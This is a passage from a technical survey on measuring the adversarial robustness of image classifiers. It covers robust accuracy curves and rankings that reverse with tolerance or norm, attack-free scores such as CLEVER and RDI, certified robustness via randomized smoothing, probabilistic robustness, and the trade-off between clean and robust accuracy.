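The area under the robust accuracy curve equals the mean minimum change. Suppose four inputs have minimum changes of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. Robust accuracy is 75% until ε reaches 0.2, then 50% until 0.4, then 25% until 1.0, and zero after that. Each input adds a strip to the area that is a quarter high and as long as its minimum change, so the total area is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.4, which is also the mean. In general,

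$$\int_0^\infty \Pr(\rho > \varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[\rho]$$

In the two-class example, the area under the whole curve is thus 1.004.

### Rankings that reverse with the tolerance

A single point on the curve can mislead because two curves can cross. To see this, suppose that the objects in the two-class example have a second measurement, with means of +0.8 and −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A second classifier, called "narrow" here because its data spread less, answers by the sign of this measurement. The attacker can shift either measurement by up to ε. The robust errors are:

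| ε | Original classifier | Narrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 0.38% |
| 0.25 | 6.68% | 3.34% |
| 0.50 | 15.87% | 15.87% |
| 0.75 | 30.85% | 43.38% |
| 1.00 | 50.00% | 74.75% |

The narrow classifier has few inputs very close to the boundary, so it does better against small shifts. But its inputs are closer to the boundary on average, so it does worse against large ones. An evaluator would therefore choose the narrow classifier after testing only at 0.25, but the original after testing only at 0.75.

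Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found the same effect in real networks. They compared the robust errors of CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained in different ways:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
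|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a tolerance of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from 5 points ahead of training on a provable bound to 19 points behind. The networks are small. The errors were measured with PGD, so the true errors may be higher. All three tolerances are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

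Risse and colleagues also proved that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any finite number of times as the tolerance changes. Given any two finite lists of tolerances with none in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers, both perfect on unaltered inputs, such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every tolerance on the first list and the other at every tolerance on the second. This doesn't mean that real curves cross constantly. Still, of 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three leading conferences, 12 gave results for only one tolerance, so readers couldn't see whether the curves crossed.

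Training for one tolerance can also shape the curve. A method that pushes the boundary to just beyond ε will score well at ε but may fail at slightly larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1 for two networks trained at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.1, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They call this a possible sign of overfitting to the tolerance. Plotting the full curve makes such a change visible.

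The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking. For a linear classifier, the minimum change is $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by $\lVert w \rVert_2$ under ℓ2 and by $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, under ℓ∞. Suppose one classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 100 weights of 0.1. Both have $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 1$, so for an input with a score of 1, the minimum ℓ2 change is 1 for both. Under ℓ∞, the minimum is still 1 for the first classifier but only 0.1 for the second, because small shifts in all 100 features add up.

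Switching norms therefore stretches each linear classifier's curve by its own factor, so two curves that never meet under one norm can cross under another. With nonlinear classifiers, the curve's shape can also change. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola-shaped boundary. The ℓ2 curve jumped from 0% to 100% failures at ε = 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rose gradually.

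When curves cross, someone has to decide which part of the range matters. Risse and colleagues suggest comparing ε with the distance between real examples of different classes. The closest such pair is 0.88 apart under ℓ∞ for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 for German traffic signs. A tolerance of 0.3 would be too large for the traffic signs, since it would let an attacker turn some signs into others. It is probably too large for the digits as well, although Risse and colleagues consider it reasonable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that people read a different digit in 21% of cases. A possible image of another class can be much closer than any in the dataset.

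### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often want a single figure that covers many tolerances. The area under the curve is the obvious choice, but it depends on where the evaluator stops. For the two classifiers above, the full areas are 1.004 for the original and 0.800 for the narrow one. If the evaluator stops at ε = 0.5, the areas are 0.463 and 0.475, and the order reverses. The full area includes robustness to changes so large that no attacker could make them, or that they would alter the true class of a real picture. A cut-off avoids this, but the evaluator must then choose an ε, which the curve was meant to make unnecessary.

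The area also depends on clean accuracy, because it equals clean accuracy multiplied by the mean minimum change needed to flip the inputs first answered correctly. A classifier that is right on 90% of inputs, with a mean of 0.4 among them, has an area of 0.36, and so does one that is right on 60% with a mean of 0.6. Cinà and colleagues argue that this makes the area unfair for comparing models with different clean accuracies. As with the two denominators for attack success rate, the objection holds for someone studying how easily correct answers flip, but not for someone who has to rely on the answers.

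An operator can also start with the robust accuracy they need and use the curve to find the largest ε at which the classifier still reaches it. At 90%, the original classifier withstands shifts up to 0.36 and the narrow one up to 0.42. At 50%, the largest shifts are the medians, 1.0 for the original and 0.8 for the narrow one. The operator still has to make a choice, but may find it easier to state an acceptable error rate than to guess an attacker's limit.

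*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) fits a smooth growth curve to each network's results under random noise, puts the curves on a common scale, and scores each by how often it wins, meaning the average share of the range over which it lies below the others. The same rule can be applied to attacks, but it ignores the size of each win. Over tolerances from 0 to 1, the original and narrow classifiers would each score 0.5, although the narrow classifier never leads by more than a few percentage points and ends up almost 25 points behind. The score also depends on which competitors the evaluator includes.

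Adversarial hypervolume, from Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, replaces right and wrong answers with confidence. For each input and each size of change, an attack looks for the lowest score $p_y$ that it can force the classifier to give the true class. With $m$ classes, the measure rescales that score to

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{\log p_y}{\log m}\right)$$

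which is 1 when the classifier is certain of the true class and 0 when $p_y$ is no better than an even spread over all classes. The hypervolume is the area under this quantity as the change grows from 0 to ε, which the evaluator approximates from ten equally spaced sizes and averages over inputs.

Guo, Gong and colleagues compared hypervolume with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255, an undefended network had a hypervolume of 0.09, and most of the adversarially trained ones scored between 0.6 and 0.76. Hypervolume therefore separates defended from undefended networks, as robust accuracy does, but the two measures often rank the defended networks differently. A network with 60.27% robust accuracy scored 0.7502, while one with 72.35% scored 0.7019.

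Part of the disagreement could come from the measure giving credit for wrong answers. If a ten-class network gives the true class 0.3 and another class 0.6, its answer is wrong, but the formula still gives 0.48. A second version of the measure removes this credit by subtracting the highest rival score from the true class's score. The two networks stay in the same order, at 0.5075 and 0.4286, so the disagreement must have another cause.

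Differences in confidence are the likely explanation, and Guo, Gong and colleagues suggest that the stronger networks are less confident. But temperature scaling changes confidence without affecting robustness. In the earlier example, it lowered the first class's score from 0.67 to 0.51. If that class is the true one, its contribution to the hypervolume falls from 0.63 to 0.38, even though every answer and every input's minimum change stay the same. Hypervolume therefore mixes robustness with calibration, so a comparison between networks that differ in both is hard to interpret.

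### Scores that need no attack

All the measures so far need an attack to estimate them, and inherit its weaknesses. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, estimates the minimum change from how steeply the logits change around an input. If the classifier picks class $c$, the gap between its logit and that of a rival class $j$ has to shrink to zero before the answer can switch to $j$. When the gap is 3 and can't shrink by more than 6 per unit of change, the switch takes a change of at least 0.5. The smallest such value over all rivals is a lower bound on the minimum change:

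$$\min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{L_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the steepest slope of the gap within a set distance of $x$. With the exact $L_j$, the formula, capped at that distance, would give a certified radius, meaning that no smaller change could alter the answer. In the two-class example the slope is the same everywhere, so the formula gives the exact minimum change.

Nobody can check a deep network's slope at every point, so CLEVER estimates $L_j$ by sampling. It measures the slope at 1,024 random points near the input, keeps the steepest, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits the 500 maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest values of a bounded quantity, and uses the distribution's upper limit as its estimate of $L_j$. CLEVER doesn't run an attack, but with these settings it needs 512,000 gradient calculations for each input and rival class, far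 more than a 100-step attack.

Weng and colleagues checked CLEVER against two attacks on 11 networks. A true lower bound can't exceed the size of any change that flips the answer. For two ImageNet networks, CLEVER exceeded the ℓ2 size of the change found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on at most 4% of images. For a third, Inception-v3, it did so on between 15% and 25%, depending on the target class. CLEVER was not a valid lower bound for those images, although Weng and colleagues describe the differences as fairly small.

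The results are worse for one digit classifier with a defence that caps the values that units inside the network can pass on. For attacks aimed at a random class, the defence raised the average CLEVER score from 1.227 to 2.565, which suggests that it doubled the network's robustness. But on the same images and targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a slightly smaller average change after the defence (1.923) than before it (2.005). CLEVER's estimated lower bound for the defended network is therefore higher, on average, than the changes that fooled it.

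Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make CLEVER's error arbitrarily large. The method adds a layer in front of a vulnerable network that rounds every pixel to one of the levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. The network behaves almost exactly as before, but its output now changes in jumps and is flat between them, as with thermometer encoding. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures slopes of zero and gives the network an excellent score. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow points out that very steep ramps satisfy the theory and cause the same failure. Rounding inside a computer can also flatten slopes by accident, and the user gets no warning.

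*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation at the network's output, and samples enough points that it is likely to escape small regions with misleading gradients. The paper treats rounding layers as a separate case. Its reply is reasonable for a flat patch around one input, but it doesn't address the example with steep ramps, where the function is flat at almost every point and more samples would give the same wrong estimate.

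A more recent score is genuinely fast. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose the Robustness Difference Index, which uses only unaltered inputs. It takes the features that the network computes just before its final layer and groups the test inputs by predicted class. The intra-class distance is the average distance from an input's features to the centre of its group. The inter-class distance is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. The index is

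$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\text{inter} - \text{intra}}{\max(\text{inter}, \text{intra})}$$

so tight groups that lie far apart score close to 1. The reasoning is that such inputs should be far from the boundary. Computing the index took an average of 4.4 seconds per network, against 133 seconds for PGD.

Song and colleagues compared RDI with the average success rate of four attacks on ordinarily trained image classifiers, and with that of one attack on speech classifiers. In all six datasets, RDI ranked the networks in exactly the same order as the attacks did, but the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, which can move a pixel by at most 0.025 from where the attack starts, although the tolerance was 0.1. It left up to 27% of answers unchanged. In the hypervolume study, an undefended network kept only 1.65% of its answers at a tolerance less than a third as large. RDI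 may therefore have predicted only which networks best resist a weak attack, and a strong attack at 0.1 might have left no differences to rank.

There is even less evidence for defended networks. RDI rose, as it should, for almost all networks after adversarial training, but Song and colleagues report no attack results for the retrained networks. Their experiments therefore don't establish whether RDI can distinguish a good defence from a mediocre one, or from one that only hides its gradients.

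The formula also contains neither a norm nor a tolerance, so it ranks two classifiers the same way at every tolerance, even if their curves cross. In the two-class example, with the measurement as the only feature, the original classifier has an RDI of about 0.61 and the narrow one about 0.70. The narrow classifier therefore ranks higher, although it does worse at tolerances above 0.5. Distances between features also needn't match distances between inputs. Suppose someone records the original measurements at a tenth of their size, and the classifier's first step multiplies them by ten. The features and the RDI stay the same, but the median change an attacker needs to make to the recorded values falls from 1 to 0.1.

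## Tolerance that can be proved

CLEVER can overestimate the minimum change because it only samples the network's slope. A certificate replaces the estimate with a proof. An input's certified radius is a size of change up to which the answer provably stays the same, whatever attacks people invent later. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier answers correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound:

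$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

### The gap between proof and attack

A failed proof, like a failed attack, leaves an input undecided. Proofs often fail because they rely on approximations. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, replaces each pixel value with the range it can take, then calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer. If the true class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction.

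These ranges are usually too wide. Suppose an input value lies between 0.3 and 0.5, two units each copy it, and the gap between two logits is 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second. The gap is always 0.1, so the predicted class never changes. But interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so the proof fails because the range includes negative values.

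Exact verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried one on an adversarially trained seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 8/255. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.99%. The verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, so they put certified accuracy at about zero. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere between 0% and 42%.

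They then trained a second network of the same design to do well on both adversarial examples and interval bounds. It scored 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The first network scored about five points higher under AutoAttack and may still be more robust, but nobody can prove it.

### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to analyse the inside of a network, which gets harder as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, need only the network's answers. They turn any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

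$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had proposed the same method with looser guarantees.

Suppose $f$ chooses class A on a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, with $p$ above one half, and an attacker moves $x$ by an ℓ2 distance $r$. Cohen et al. show that, among all base classifiers with this share at $x$, A's share falls the most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move.

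For that classifier, only the noise along the direction of the move matters, and this noise is normal with standard deviation σ. A share of $p$ therefore puts the boundary at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The move brings the boundary closer by $r$, so A's share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half, and A keeps winning, as long as $r$ is less than

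$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Since no base classifier can do worse, $R$ is a certified radius for every $f$, including networks far too large for an exact verifier.

In the two-class example, the classifier is linear, so the bound is exact. With σ = 0.5, a plus input at $x = 0.4$ receives Φ(0.8) = 78.8% of the votes. The certified radius is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is the true minimum change needed to alter the prediction.

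The bound can be far too cautious for other classifiers. One example is a base classifier, smoothed with σ = 1, that outputs "minus" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "plus" everywhere else. At $x = 0$, "plus" gets 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But "minus" gets its largest share of votes there, so the smoothed classifier outputs "plus" for every input and no shift can change the result.

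### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the leading class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

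Suppose σ is 0.5 and the leading class gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on $p$ is 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63. A change of that size could shift every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, or a single value by about 160.

If the leading class gets only 50,300 votes, it has a majority, but the lower bound is 0.498, so the procedure abstains. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, like a wrong answer.

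The procedure abstains in some cases because it makes the simplifying assumption that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. The full formula for the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_B$ is the runner-up's share. With shares of 45% and 20%, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler formula certifies nothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the difference matters most when the noise is strong and the votes are widely spread. The simple version is still used, for example in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), with 10,000 votes per CIFAR-10 picture.

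Cohen and colleagues also give a procedure for everyday use that takes less computation and returns a class but no radius. It abstains unless the top class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. When 100 votes split between two classes, the leader needs at least 67. On unaltered ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise that rate by pushing the votes close to a tie. Within the radius, the certificate rules out a change of class but not abstention.

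### Certified accuracy at a radius

The noise level σ determines which radii the procedure can certify. Cohen and colleagues report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, where radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy:

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
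| 1.00 | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.50 | 0% | 8% | 14% |

The curves cross, so the best σ depends on the radius. The zeros for σ = 0.25 come from the vote count and don't reveal a weakness in the classifier. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 0.95 here. More votes would raise this limit only slowly.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 pictures could have about ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this in one ImageNet experiment, and the correction made almost no difference.

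### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise the certified accuracy curve with the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers and abstentions as zero. This average equals the area under the curve, for the same reason that the mean minimum change equals the area under the robust accuracy curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this average.

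Their main objection is that very easy inputs dominate the average, because the radius grows increasingly fast as $p$ approaches 1. With 100,000 votes, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.76 on a difficult input adds no more than that, and raising it adds nothing if it stays below one half.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, given enough votes. They compare such a classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every input, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. The table shows their results for up to 200 votes, and the same calculation for the usual 100,000:

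| Votes per input | Always the same answer | 90% of votes right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice between 50 and 200 votes, although neither classifier changes. At 100,000 votes, the classifier that clearly ranks first gets half of all unaltered inputs wrong.

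Sun and colleagues tested whether this matters for real networks by deliberately neglecting difficult inputs during training. They started with ordinary training on noisy pictures, then dropped the pictures with low $p$, showed the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise that still caused errors. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.562 to 0.760, just above the best earlier method's 0.757. Clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 57.6% to 54.8%. On ImageNet, the same method reproduced 85% to 97% of earlier methods' gains over plain noise training.

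Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 did rise, from 23.7% to 38.9%, so someone worried about changes of that size might reasonably prefer the new network. Sun and colleagues say that the field has made progress. But the average radius doesn't show what the network lost at small radii. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that modified the network and claimed the best results to date. Seven based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of $p$ over the test set.

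### Certified results in 2026

Certified accuracy is still low on anything harder than handwritten digits. In the table below, the ℓ∞ results come from Melis and colleagues, and the ℓ2 results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
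| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network with a specialised design does better, with 40.39% certified accuracy, but one of the networks in the hypervolume study kept 72.35% accuracy under attack at the same tolerance. The gap is probably due in part to the limits of proof methods, and may also be due to attacks that nobody has found yet.

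Hu and colleagues build each layer so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs. This gives a proven limit on how steeply the logits can change, and putting that limit into the CLEVER formula produces a certified radius. The certificate is certain and needs no votes, but at radius 1 on ImageNet, their network of about two billion parameters reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019.

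Smoothing's main practical drawback is that certification is slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports an almost tenfold speed-up. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than methods that use diffusion models, but the diffusion-based methods still certify more on ImageNet.

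Claims to the best result need checking against other papers' tables. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, the highest of the methods it compares. But Sun and colleagues list 48.2% for an earlier method at the same radius and noise level.

### Robustness to most changes

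Certificates require every change within the radius to be harmless. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider this too conservative, because a few rare changes can decide the result. In their measure, probabilistic robustness, changes are drawn at random from the allowed set. An input passes if the classifier answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a small share of changes the evaluator is willing to ignore. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) estimates the probability that the answer to each input stays the same, without setting a cut-off.

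In the two-class example at ε = 0.5, a random shift changes the answer for a plus input at 0.4 with probability 0.1, so the input passes at ρ = 0.1 but fails at ρ = 0.01. Of all inputs, 15.4% fail at ρ = 0.01, close to the robust error of 15.87%.

The two measures diverge when an input has many values. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values each, almost all of a random change runs parallel to the decision boundary. If random changes have ℓ2 size up to ε, an input 0.042ε from the boundary keeps its classification under 99% of them, but an attacker can change that classification using 4.2% of the allowed distance.

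Robey and colleagues found an equally wide separation in real networks. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Passes at ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their own training method produced a network that withstands at least 99% of random changes on 88.55% of inputs, but the PGD attack fooled it on almost every input. The pass rate is useful for judging resistance to random noise, such as from a poor camera, but not to an attacker who searches for changes that fool the network.

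Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but it takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies and needs much stronger noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 size of about 28, yet smoothing certified a change of only 0.63 in the worked case above.

In *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared training methods across 229 networks. They conclude that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness too, usually more than methods designed for that purpose, while training on random changes gives almost no protection against strong attacks. The comparison of pass rates depends partly on which inputs are counted. Zhang and colleagues count only those the network classified correctly before they were changed, and they criticise Robey's code for including the others.

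For one CIFAR-10 network design, with random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value and ρ = 0.01, the pass rate among correctly classified inputs is 98.01% after adversarial training and 94.9% after training on uniform noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all inputs that pass, which is 82.2% after adversarial training and 89.4% after noise training. With changes of up to 0.12, adversarial training gives the higher average probability of a correct answer, both over all inputs and over only those classified correctly before the changes. It also leaves the network with 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with almost zero after noise training.

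## What resilience costs in accuracy

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but they misclassify more unaltered images. In Robey and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable or result from current training methods and limited data.

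In the two-class example with a single measurement, a cut-off at zero gives both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error at any tolerance below 1. The two goals can conflict when a classifier has more than one measurement. Suppose it can use both measurements from the earlier comparison, the original one (means of ±1, standard deviation 0.5) and the narrow one (means of ±0.8, standard deviation 0.3), and that they vary independently within each class. The best rule for unaltered inputs weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance and adds the results. Its clean error is 0.04%. But if an attacker can shift both measurements by up to 0.9, the narrow one usually ends up on the wrong side of zero, and the rule's robust error is 55.8%. Ignoring the narrow measurement lowers the robust error to 42.1% but raises the clean error to 2.28%.

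### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

An early sign that accuracy and robustness conflict came from undefended networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image could make the more accurate ones misclassify it. On its fitted curve for the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the change needed falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The paper's explanation is that more accurate networks are more sensitive to small differences. For example, sensitivity to the fine differences between dog breeds helps a network tell them apart, but it may also let smaller changes cause errors.

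*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally likely. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other, where $\eta$ is small.

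With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03, and the accuracy drops to 0.13%. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

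Tsipras and his co-authors proved that no classifier can have the best of both. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, the clean error is at most $\delta$ and the tolerance is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

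The limit comes from inputs on which the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features the other. Without an attack, these are the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack, the other 95% of inputs look just like them, but now a classifier should follow the strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of such inputs, because a fifth of 5% already uses up its 1% of errors. Under attack it is then right on at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%. (On the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong class. Answering against all of them would cost far more clean accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy.)

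More training data can't lift this limit, because it holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is another name for clean error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across. In the two-class example at ε = 0.5, the robust error of 15.87% consists of 2.28% natural error and 13.59% boundary error.

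TRADES, the training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues built on this split, adds two penalties together. One is for wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The other is for any difference between the network's output on an input and its output on the most damaging altered copy that a short PGD search can find. The developer chooses how much weight the second penalty gets. The table shows the effect of that weight on a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.031, with boundary error calculated as the difference between the two accuracies:

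| Weight on robustness | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight rises, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increased accuracy under attack by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points and increased accuracy under attack by only 6.0. The attack used only 20 steps, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. On handwritten digits at a tolerance of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and increased accuracy under attack by 4.6.

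Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, proposes a different relation, for accuracy under one given way of altering the inputs. Let $A$ be clean accuracy, $\tilde A$ the accuracy after the alteration, and $A^*$ the share of inputs whose answer stays the same. Rearranged slightly, Liu's formula is

$$\tilde A = A A^* + (1 - A)(1 - A^*)$$

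An answer is right after the alteration if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. According to the formula, raising clean accuracy lowers $\tilde A$ only if $A^*$ is below one half. For example, if 40% of answers stay the same, raising clean accuracy from 90% to 95% lowers $\tilde A$ from 42% to 41%.

Liu's stated conditions, that all classes are equally common in both the data and the classifier's answers, aren't sufficient. The proof also assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. In addition, the formula counts every changed wrong answer as a correction, which is only valid with two classes. If a classifier guesses at random among ten classes and then changes every answer at random, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% instead of 10%.

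Liu's formula overestimates robust accuracy in the two-class example, even though the example meets Liu's stated conditions, because a worst-case attack changes only right answers. At ε = 0.5, clean accuracy is 97.72% and 86.41% of answers stay the same, so the formula gives 84.75%, while the true robust accuracy is 84.13%. The gap is small because the classifier makes few errors on clean inputs. The formula therefore suits random noise better than deliberate attack, while the split into natural and boundary error is exact for deliberate attack.

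Zhang, Xing and colleagues also give an extreme example of the trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of another strip. A classifier that labels every input "plus" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error. However, moving an input into the next strip changes its true class, so the perfect classifier still labels it correctly and the altered input isn't really an adversarial example.

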